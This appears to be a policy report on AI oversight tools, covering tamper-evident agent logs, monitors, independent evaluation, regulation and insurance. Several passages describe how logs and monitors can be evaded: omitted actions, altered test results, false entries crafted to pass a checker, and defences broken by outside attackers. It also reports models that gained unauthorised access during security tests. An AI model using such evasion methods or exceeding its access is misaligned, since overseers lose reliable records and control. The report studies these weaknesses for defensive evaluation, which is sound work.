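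The scale has limits for AI because its designers had predictable hardware and software in mind. *RAIL* (2026) describes case studies in which commercially mature systems at level 9 scored as low as 1 on a second scale that also covers factors such as governance and data quality. These limits matter more for a monitor that relies on a language model than for a hash chain, which works the same way on any computer. NASA's scale also has no level for equipment whose user wants it to miss something, since a spacecraft's crew wants accurate instruments.

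### What a signature leaves open

Tamper-evident records show the limits of a demonstration especially clearly, because a log can pass every check and still be incomplete or false.

Zhao proves this for missing actions. Suppose the bank says that a person approved every email its agent sent. The log lists two emails, both approved. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third that nobody approved, and the log left it out. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both. Either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of the histories, so the auditor can only answer that the log doesn't settle the question. Signatures, hash chains and public timestamps don't help, because they pass every check in both histories.

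Disproving the bank's claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. To disprove the claim, an auditor needs only one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include that email. To support it, an auditor needs evidence that rules out any unapproved email, such as the log of a mail gateway that every message must pass through and that the agent's team doesn't control. The proof assumes that this second record is accurate. Zhao did not test the method on real agents.

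A genuine log entry can also mislead. In another of Zhao's examples, the log shows that an employee confirmed an email, but the confirmation came from the agent's own chat window, and the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. Dai and colleagues built a harder case, in which the software driving an agent changed failed test results to passes before either the AI model or the log received them. An outside copy of the model's traffic therefore contained the same false results. A second outside record showed whether each program had ended in an error, and it exposed the changes in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

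El-Bey would have no motive to hide anything in a demonstration, since no customer would need compensating and the purpose would be to produce a complete log. The demonstration therefore can't show whether a bank facing a lawsuit would keep its records complete. The bank could run an agent through a second account that bypassed the recorder, and every entry in its log would still pass El-Bey's checker.

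A demonstration can catch accidental omissions, though, if the builder keeps a second record for comparison. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the agent's records left out actions that were in the model's replies. When a reply contained several actions at once, the software rejected it and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had a separate copy of the traffic.

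A tamper-evident record also limits how long a deployer has to cheat. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an attacker takes over the recording computer at some point, and they promise to protect only the records made before then. A dishonest deployer controls the computer from the start, so it can leave out an action as it happens. But if the tool publishes a fingerprint of the record every hour, the deployer has at most an hour to decide whether to falsify it. A customer may not complain about mortgage advice for six weeks, and by then the bank can't remove the conversation without leaving a trace.

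Better designs can narrow the gap. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering the entries on each channel an agent uses, such as its calls to tools and its messages to other agents. Separate software that the agent can't steer keeps the count. If the log goes from entry 42 to entry 44, an auditor can tell that one is missing. The numbering doesn't reveal actions on a channel that nobody records.

A log's operator can also withhold entries when someone asks to see them. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that a person who requests all the receipts for an agent can check each one that arrives, but can't tell whether any are missing. One remedy is to send every receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding one would require all the operators to cooperate.

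An auditor could also test whether a record is complete by taking actions that should appear in it. Suppose a bank's recorder misses 5% of conversations at random. If 50 test customers contact the assistant and the auditor later asks for their entries, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. This works well for accidental omissions. But a bank that deleted only conversations likely to end in a lawsuit would keep all 50 if they were harmless, so the test customers would have to provoke the kind of mistake the bank might want to hide.

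### How much a result should change a buyer's mind

A successful demonstration should raise q, the deployer's estimate of the chance that the tool will work in its hands. The increase should be smaller if a tool that doesn't work for others could easily pass the same test.

Suppose a bank starts with q at 0.2. It thinks a demonstration would succeed 95% of the time if the tool works for others and 70% of the time if it doesn't. The second figure is high because the builder picks an agent that suits the tool and knows how to get around its faults. By Bayes' rule, a success raises q to

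(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70) = 0.25

The next table applies the same formula to other results, again with invented percentages.

| What the bank learns | Chance if the tool works for others | Chance if it doesn't | q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A builder-run demonstration succeeded | 95% | 70% | 0.25 |
| A builder-run demonstration failed | 5% | 30% | 0.04 |
| A six-month third-party deployment succeeded | 60% | 10% | 0.60 |
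| A six-month third-party deployment failed | 40% | 90% | 0.10 |
| The tool has no adopter | 90% | 98% | 0.19 |

The ratio between the two percentages determines how much q changes. A tool that works is only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed in a demonstration as one that doesn't, but six times as likely to succeed in a third-party deployment. A tool that doesn't work is six times as likely to fail a demonstration as one that does. Demonstrations are therefore much better at ruling out bad tools than at identifying good ones.

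The example deployer needs a q above 0.4 to adopt if it has no legal exposure or disclosure cost, and above 0.625 if it has both. A successful demonstration alone doesn't bring q above either threshold, and a successful third-party deployment alone brings it above only the lower one. If the tool has passed both tests, q rises to 0.67, above both thresholds, so a demonstration can change the decision of a buyer that already has better evidence. This assumes the two results are independent, and q would be somewhat lower if both tests could miss the same weakness.

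The calculation also assumes that the builder reports the first attempt. In three independent attempts, a tool that doesn't work for others would succeed at least once 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), so a reported success would raise q only from 0.2 to 0.204. If the builder reruns the demonstration until it succeeds, q stays at 0.2, because a success is certain either way. The builder may not intend to mislead anyone, since fixing a bug and trying again is ordinary engineering, but the buyer needs to know how many attempts there were.

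Most tools from small projects have no adopter, whether or not they work, so having none is weak evidence against a tool. This applies to the tools in the eight funding applications that named no independent deployer. It would be a much worse sign if a company had used a tool for six months and then dropped it.

### How to make a builder-run test more convincing

A small project can design a demonstration that a bad tool would probably fail, even though it can't force a bank to try its tool. Suppose a stricter test cuts the pass rate from 70% to 30% for tools that don't work for others, and from 95% to 90% for tools that do. A success would then raise q from 0.2 to 0.43, just enough for the example deployer to adopt the tool if it had no legal exposure or disclosure cost.

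Publishing the plan beforehand prevents a builder from adjusting the rules to fit the results. Dai and colleagues checked 115 unaltered records for signs of falsification, using a list of exceptions for text that an agent's software may legitimately add. With the exceptions they had named in advance, the check wrongly flagged 37 records, or 32%. After they read the records and added more exceptions, it flagged one. They reported both figures, but a builder who published only the second would seem to have almost no false alarms. The added exceptions seem to have been sound, because the check raised no false alarms in later runs for which the researchers had fixed the rules beforehand.

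The researchers also reported their failures. Of the 59 predictions they registered for their later experiments, 45 came true, and they listed those that didn't. In another part of the study, they had decided in advance that human judges should agree with an AI model's verdicts at least 80% of the time. The judges agreed on 26 of 33, one short of the target, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the properties this comparison covered. A buyer has more reason to believe a builder's good results when the builder also publishes its failures.

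It also helps if someone other than the builder chooses the cases. For major American weapons, the Defense Department's director of operational testing must approve the test plan in writing before the test begins. Contractors that helped develop the weapon may not set the criteria, and computer simulation alone doesn't count. The director sends the same report to Congress and the Secretary of Defense, and full production can't begin until Congress has it. A solo developer couldn't afford such a process, but El-Bey could ask a sceptical bank engineer to pick the agent and the tasks and keep them secret until the day of the demonstration.

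Outsiders can also act as a deployer with something to hide. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules of their check and asked it to slip false entries into records. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. The researchers repaired a stricter version of the check, which then caught all 50 attempts in a second round but also wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one agent. El-Bey could offer a reward to anyone who got an action past the recorder. Such a test is probably the closest a builder can come to simulating a reluctant deployer, but a real deployer would have more access than the builder gives participants.

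Open code and data let buyers examine the results behind an overall score. Zhao reran a public benchmark that Zhao had helped create for tools that detect when an agent has more permissions than it needs. The score runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, but flagging every agent would have scored 0.601. The same rules scored from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on where the data came from. Anyone can repeat the analysis because the code and the exact software versions are public. VERITAS already has public code and a public checker, so El-Bey would mainly need to add the plan, the outside cases and a full list of attempts.

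### What AI companies' own figures leave out

Leading AI developers also test the monitors they run on their internal agents. They write synthetic attacks, which are records containing the kind of harmful action a badly behaved agent might take, and count how many the monitor flags.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines what companies publish about these tests. GovAI knew of only two companies that had published anything, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders could not judge from this information how well the monitoring works overall. A company may report how many attacks its monitor flags but not how many of those flags pass later filters and reach a person. It may also report that the monitor catches everything employees notice, which means little if employees notice only obvious cases.

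GovAI wants companies to publish how much of their agents' activity the monitors cover, how many synthetic attacks reach a reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. It also wants the synthetic attacks to resemble real ones. The omissions can make a large difference. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the attacks it sees but covers only 90% of activity. If 70% of flagged attacks get through the filters and reviewers escalate 80% of those, the share of attacks that leads to a response is

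0.90 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.45

The company could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate while responding to fewer than half of all attacks.

Even a coverage figure can mislead if the unmonitored activity is unusually risky. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer that reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was unmonitored. Its monitoring still missed a serious incident because one kind of monitor did not run on the tests in which the incident happened. Investigators later estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records they reviewed.

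A small project that builds a monitor could easily publish most of GovAI's figures for its own demonstration. The figure for how reviewers respond would be the least informative, because the reviewers would be the builder's staff and would know that attacks were coming.

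## How results change when someone other than the builder runs the test

No published study seems to have compared builders' demonstrations of AI oversight tools with third-party deployments of the same tools. Such a study would be hard to do while so few of the tools have an independent deployer. But researchers in medicine, education, crime prevention and public policy have compared developers' results with other people's, which usually showed smaller benefits and sometimes none. Some of the reasons apply to oversight tools in general, and others only to certain kinds.

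### A hospital alert that did worse than its maker reported

The closest parallel to an AI monitor is a hospital alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, offers a model that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. In its own documents, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

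In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total. Doctors had already given antibiotics in time in all but 183 of the cases it caught, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert could have helped.

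Part of the gap came from how each side measured accuracy. The Michigan team judged the model on whole hospital stays. When they judged it on predictions for the next four to 24 hours instead, the AUC rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. The model also took into account whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which doctors often do because they already suspect sepsis. This can make a model look accurate even when it adds nothing to what doctors already know. *Transforming sepsis management* adds that accuracy figures like these depend heavily on how researchers define a case and how common sepsis is among the patients.

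Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as a customer should before using it. A different alert threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Retraining the model on local records might have changed the AUC.

Outsiders' results also varied widely. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of Epic's first model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. A hospital that read only the test with the highest AUC would have thought Epic's figures were right.

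In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which trains on each hospital's own records (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found that this version did much better, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But most of its alerts were false, and staff had many to deal with, which can also happen with an AI monitor.

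### When developers study their own programmes

Education offers one of the most direct comparisons, because developers and independent researchers have often tested the same teaching programme. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (2020), Wolf, Morrison and colleagues used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of education research. After controlling for other differences between studies, they found that effects were 1.7 times as large in studies the developer ran or paid for as in independent studies of the same programme. They also found evidence that the gap did not arise simply because developers chose to evaluate more effective programmes.

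The researchers aren't sure what causes the gap, but they found some evidence that developers are more likely to withhold disappointing results. An independent researcher usually has to report to a government or foundation whatever the outcome, while a developer can decide not to release a report. Selective reporting alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a developer honestly runs four studies that find effects of 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.2, for an average of 0.1. If the developer publishes only the best two, the published average is 0.175, or 1.75 times the average of all four.

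Little of this requires dishonesty. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that there were probably some cases of fraud, but that developers mostly believe in their products and want a study that makes those products look good. The same would be true of most people who build oversight tools.

Selective reporting also explains most of a larger gap in public policy, between the results of nudges in academic journals and in government trials. A nudge is a small change in how people meet a choice, such as a reworded letter reminding them to apply for a benefit. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares trials in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest US government nudge teams. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

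The government sample included every trial, so nobody could leave out the failures. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of the gap, and that small samples made the problem worse. Small trials give erratic results, so journals that prefer striking findings will publish many that were partly luck. Removing 70% of the 7.3-point gap would lower the journals' average to about 3.6 points. Most of the remaining difference came from the kinds of nudge each group tried, so this comparison is less direct than the one in education.

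In 2005 Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan analysed 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop people from offending. Trials run by a programme's developers found large effects on average, while trials run by independent evaluators found an average effect close to zero. The gap led to an argument about its cause.

In 2009 the criminologist Manuel Eisner set out two explanations for why programmes tend to show better results when their developers run the test. On the cynical view, developers' hopes or financial interests bias their results. On the high-fidelity view, the developers' results are accurate, because developers train staff properly and make sure the staff follow the programme, while others deliver a weaker version. Eisner thought the evidence was consistent with the cynical view and wanted researchers to test it.

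Recording how closely staff followed the programme in each trial can help tell these explanations apart. If the gap disappears among trials where staff followed it equally well, that supports the high-fidelity view. Critics of Eisner replied that bias can run in both directions. They described a case where independent evaluators found a more favourable result than the developers had, and suggested that some developers try especially hard to find harm in their own programmes, while some outsiders would enjoy discrediting a famous one.

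If the builder's results were biased, the oversight tool never worked as well as reported, and a buyer should expect less from it even with the builder's help. If the builder ran the tool better than others did, a buyer might get the same results by paying the builder for training and support.

### The same programme in other hands

An experiment in Kenya tested whether a programme's results depend on who runs it. In earlier trials run by a charity, pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, and the government decided to adopt the idea nationally. Tessa Bold and colleagues randomly divided 192 schools into three equal groups. The charity World Vision ran the programme in one, the government ran it in another, and the third got no extra teacher. The contracts were the same, and the researchers used the same tests in every school.

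Test scores rose by roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the charity's schools and not at all in the government's. Selective reporting can't explain the gap, because one team measured and published both results, and differences between the teachers explained little of it. The researchers' evidence pointed to political and bureaucratic opposition, which delayed the government's programme and changed how people understood the contracts. Powerful groups in the government system, including the teachers' union, opposed the programme, while the charity wanted it to work.

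Results can also fall because the first users are unusual. Electricity and gas suppliers paid Opower, an American company, to send households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), Hunt Allcott studied 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households. He used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict energy savings at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high.

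Each of the first ten trials was sound and gave the right answer for its own site, but together they were a poor guide to what the average supplier would get. Suppliers in environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up early, and their customers responded more strongly to the reports. Suppliers also sent reports first to the households that used the most energy, which had more to save.

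### Which causes apply to oversight tools

| Cause of a drop | Where it appeared | Tools it would affect most |
|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | Education, nudges | Monitors tested on cases that the builder chose |
| Closer support | Possibly crime prevention | Monitors that need tuning |
| Easier sites | Home energy reports | Any tool whose first users care about safety |
| Changed incentives | Kenyan schools | Records meant for outsiders to check |

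Selective reporting matters little for the hash chain in VERITAS, which buyers can test themselves, but much more for a monitor's detection rate, which depends on the test cases. Education researchers have repeatedly found that programmes look better on tests written by the programmes' designers than on independent tests. Uber and Apollo Research both created their own test cases, so buyers should expect somewhat lower detection rates on other cases.

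Close support would probably help a monitor as much as it helps a teaching programme. A builder knows which settings suit which agent and notices quickly when something breaks. A deployer can buy this help, so the drop in results from losing it is partly avoidable, but a solo developer has limited hours to sell. Someone who gives one pilot customer 40 hours a month could give ten customers only four hours each.

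The first deployers to adopt a small project's tool are likely to have staff who care about AI safety and who read its alerts promptly. To use invented figures, suppose a monitor prevents 80% of losses at companies that read alerts within an hour and 20% at companies that read them once a week. If a tenth of all deployers read them within an hour, the average across all deployers would be

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

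If the first ten customers all came from that careful tenth, they would truthfully report 80%. But early adopters could also make a tool look worse than it is. A careful company's agents may be so well designed that they rarely do anything harmful, leaving a monitor little to prevent.

Changed incentives are the most serious concern for a tool like VERITAS because a bank facing a lawsuit may not want a complete record. The Kenyan researchers could measure the outcome themselves by testing the pupils, but outsiders usually can't check a bank's records without its help. Deployers' published results may therefore overstate how well such a tool works.

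Monitors also have to deal with changes in the AI systems they watch, a problem that teaching programmes mostly don't face. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening in newer models. A year-old outside test may therefore be a worse guide to how well a monitor works now than a recent test by its builder.

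### What outsiders have found at AI companies

Outsiders have recently examined some of the monitors that leading AI developers run on their own agents. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. The evaluation group METR read a fuller internal version, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

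This is the closest AI case to the comparisons above, but METR did not test the monitors for this review. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report. They noticed a difference between what Anthropic knew and what it published, which is most like selective reporting. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses can help someone evade it. The company had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

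METR (2026) had already reported in March that a staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's monitoring and found several, though none severely undermined the main claims in an earlier Anthropic risk report. In November, with much more access, METR examined a different part of the August report, about AI systems that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In all three cases, the outsiders accepted the company's main conclusion but found problems with some of the support for it.

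Preparing for an outside review can itself turn up problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic might not have discovered the fourth incident so soon if it had not been preparing to share transcripts with METR.

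OpenAI's monitor for coding agents performed perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but the company said this test was easier for the monitor, IT Brief UK reported. OpenAI also said it couldn't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in ordinary use. Outside evaluators who later worked inside the company estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from its strongest models was eligible for monitoring, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026).

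The clearest numbers come from tests of filters and other defences against people who try to trick AI models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The outside team designed attacks for each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A determined attacker could do far better than the developers' figures implied, but a deployer guarding against its agents' ordinary mistakes wouldn't see such a large drop in performance.

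Independent tests that check commercial monitors against their makers' advertised figures are much harder to find. Uber's test of LlamaFirewall comes close, but Uber had built both a rival monitor and the benchmark. Check Point's advertised false-alarm rate would be worth testing independently.

Some evaluators want to make outside tests routine. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every place the company uses agents and would detect an agent running without permission. Evaluators would check several claims that could each turn out to be false, instead of making a general judgement about whether monitoring is good. Hobbhahn's company, Apollo Research, does such evaluations and also sells a monitor, so it would benefit if the practice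 spread. The proposal is meant for large AI developers, and a bank is unlikely to invite evaluators in for months to test a small project's tool.

### How much to discount a builder's result

The next table shows how much of the original benefit remained in five comparisons. For the sepsis model, benefit means the AUC minus 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

| Comparison | Original result | Other result | Share that remained |
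|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model: Epic and the Michigan hospital | AUC of 0.76–0.83 | AUC of 0.63 | 39–50% |
| Teaching programmes: developers and independent researchers | 1.7 times the independent result | 1 | 59% |
| Nudges: academic journals and government teams | 8.7 points | 1.4 points | 16% |
| Crime prevention: developers and independent evaluators | Large | About zero | About 0% |
| Kenyan teachers: charity and government | 0.2 standard deviations | Zero | 0% |

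A buyer could start by assuming that a monitor will deliver about half the benefit its builder reports. The sepsis and education comparisons support that figure best, because developers and outsiders tested the same product and the people using it mostly wanted it to work. Where the people running a tool would prefer it to fail, the Kenyan result is a better guide, and the buyer should assume no benefit until someone checks. The buyer doesn't need to discount a result it can reproduce in an afternoon, such as whether VERITAS detects an altered entry.

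Half is only a rough guide, and outside tests of the same sepsis model ranged from worse than guessing to as good as Epic claimed. The quality of a test also matters. Ioannidis (2005) followed up 45 highly cited medical studies that reported an effective treatment. Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six that had not assigned patients at random, but only nine of the 39 that had. A builder's careful test with a plan published in advance may deserve more trust than an outsider's casual one.

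A deployer also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. With q at 0.6 and no legal exposure or disclosure cost, the example deployer expects to gain $80,000 from a monitor that would prevent $400,000 of losses. If it halved the $400,000 because the builder ran the test, it would expect to lose $40,000. But if it had already lowered q for that reason, halving the benefit as well could lead it to reject a good tool.

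False alarms raise the running cost even if the monitor catches everything its builder promised. If the false-alarm rate turned out to be 0.5% instead of 0.25%, the $80,000 gain would become a $10,000 loss.

The deployer can check this figure with little effort. Its agents take about 33,000 actions a day, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.25% would wrongly flag about 83 of them, and one with a rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag about 167. One employee could review either number in a working day and easily see the difference. The deployer would learn more from that day about how much review work the monitor creates for it than from any average across other fields.

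The detection rate takes more work to check, since only about three actions a day are harmful and nobody knows which ones the monitor missed. The deployer's engineers could plant 50 failures based on their agents' past mistakes. If the monitor caught 45 of them, its true detection rate for failures of that kind would probably be between 78% and 97%. For rare or deliberately hidden failures that the engineers didn't think to plant, the deployer would still have to take the builder's figure and lower it.

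## Whether laws, insurers and customers bring adoption about

A deployer will spend a day counting a monitor's false alarms only if it already has some reason to want the tool. The competing explanations for low adoption differ on what could give deployers that reason. The table lists what each explanation predicts and what would count against it.

| If the main obstacle is | This should bring adoption | This would count against the view |
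|---|---|---|
| Cost | A subsidy for installation and alert review | Deployers refuse a tool that costs them nothing |
| Legal liability | A safe harbour or audit privilege | Protected deployers still keep no records |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Pressure the deployer can't ignore, from a regulator, insurer or customer | Many deployers volunteer for public tests |
| Lack of trust | A funded pilot that produces a reference customer | Similar deployers still refuse after a successful pilot |
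| Large suppliers' products | A rule that a supplier's private logs are not enough | Deployers that refuse small projects buy nothing else either |

The incentive needed to make the example deployer adopt the tool depends on q, its estimate of the chance that the tool will work. If it sets q at 0.6, it expects to lose $10,000 by adopting, so a yearly gain S of just over $10,000 would change its decision. If it sets q at 0.25, it expects to lose $150,000, and S would have to exceed that.

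| Change | Result at q = 0.25 | Result at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$150,000 | −$10,000 |
| A subsidy pays for installation (K = 0) | −$90,000 | +$50,000 |
| A safe harbour removes the legal exposure (E = 0) | −$100,000 | +$40,000 |
| Customers who want the tool bring in $30,000 (S = $30,000) | −$120,000 | +$20,000 |
| A pilot elsewhere raises q by 0.2 | −$70,000 | +$70,000 |
| All four | +$70,000 | +$210,000 |

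Any one of the four changes is enough to persuade a confident deployer to adopt, but not a doubtful one. If confident deployers adopted after a safe harbour was introduced, that wouldn't prove liability had been their main obstacle, because a subsidy of the same value would have worked too. A remedy that fails is more informative. For example, the basic version of Apollo Research's Watcher is free, so a lack of users would count against the view that cost prevents adoption. However, customers still have to deal with its alerts, and the product is too new to judge.

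### What European law requires of deployers

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to the makers and users of high-risk systems, which include software that helps decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan. A company that deploys such a system must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system's performance and assign competent people to oversee it. If the company has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and tell the maker and the authorities. It must also keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

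Most of these duties have not started. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. The delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that explain how to comply.

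Even when the duties apply, they may do little to get a project like VERITAS adopted. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to build in automatic logging, so a deployer gets its logs with the product and can keep them on its own servers. The deployer's duty doesn't require a tamper-evident record or a copy held by someone else. Regulators can ask to see the logs, but a customer can't check them. Makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

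These duties may not apply to the bank's mortgage assistant. Software that assesses whether a person can repay a loan is high-risk, but an assistant that only explains the bank's products probably isn't. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. It also argues that regulators who check only from time to time are poorly equipped to oversee agents. If the duties do apply, six months is a short time to keep records, because a mortgage customer may not discover bad advice for years. Banking rules may require the bank to keep them longer.

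A more specific duty could create more demand. The payment card industry requires businesses that handle card data to keep audit logs for a year and to use software that detects changes to them. These businesses therefore have to buy or build change detection, though they can run the software themselves. If the European standards on logging included a similar rule, deployers would have a reason to consider tools that use hash chains. They would need an independent tool only if the rule also required that someone else be able to check the result.

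### Colorado and the American bills

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect, so nobody knows whether deployers would have bought tools to comply with it. The law would have tested whether legal protection makes deployers more willing to examine their AI systems. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, run a risk-management programme and assess the systems' impact every year, and those that complied would have had a better defence if the state accused them of discrimination.

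Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's AI Act, on May 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that it drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but keeps duties to inform consumers and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares the two laws and lists the new one's internal governance requirements as "None".

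The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start later because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging it in court. According to LawFuel, a court order blocks enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI will not file that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules.

Some demand for oversight tools may survive the repeal. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects businesses to turn to governance frameworks and standards to show that they took reasonable care. The replacement law stops developers and deployers from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination, so a bank can't make its software supplier liable instead. However, a company can follow many frameworks by writing policies and listing its AI systems, without installing a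 monitor.

American bills for independent verification have mostly applied to developers. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 813, the safe-harbour bill, originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. SB 53, which became law in 2025, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

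Approved verification bodies could become good customers for small safety projects, since they would need tools and would understand them better than a bank does. But they would earn fees from the companies they certify, and those companies might choose the most lenient body. A mandate also has to make clear whom it covers. New York City's Local Law 144 required outside audits but produced very few.

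### Insurance that excludes AI

An insurer can exclude AI accidents from its policies, or it can cover them only for companies that take precautions. So far, exclusions seem to have spread further than conditional cover. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies has been available since January from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms that many American insurers use. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and found no replacement cover from insurers under ordinary state regulation.

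Many other policies don't mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, warns that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, opposes broad exclusions, which he says could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have an interest in this argument because they earn money by arranging cover, but a bank still has a problem if it doesn't know whether its policy covers its AI assistant.

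An exclusion can make a monitor more worthwhile by leaving more of the loss with the deployer. Suppose the example deployer's insurer used to cover another $100,000 a year in losses that a working monitor would prevent. After an exclusion, the deployer bears those losses, so B rises from $400,000 to $500,000. At q = 0.6, its $10,000 loss from adopting the monitor becomes a $50,000 gain, but at q = 0.25 it would still lose $125,000.

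That calculation assumes E stays the same, but the deployer might also have to pay a larger share of the cost of any lawsuit in which the records hurt it. An exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike. It might lead a deployer to buy a monitor that prevents losses, but it gives no credit for keeping a record that outsiders can check.

### Insurance tied to testing

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, ties insurance to precautions. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that "insurers can often enforce that you do take certain steps". AIUC wrote a standard called AIUC-1 for companies that sell AI agents. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls, covering risks such as unauthorised actions and attacks hidden in an agent's inputs.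 An outside auditor reviews each company's evidence once a year, and AIUC tests the agents every quarter.

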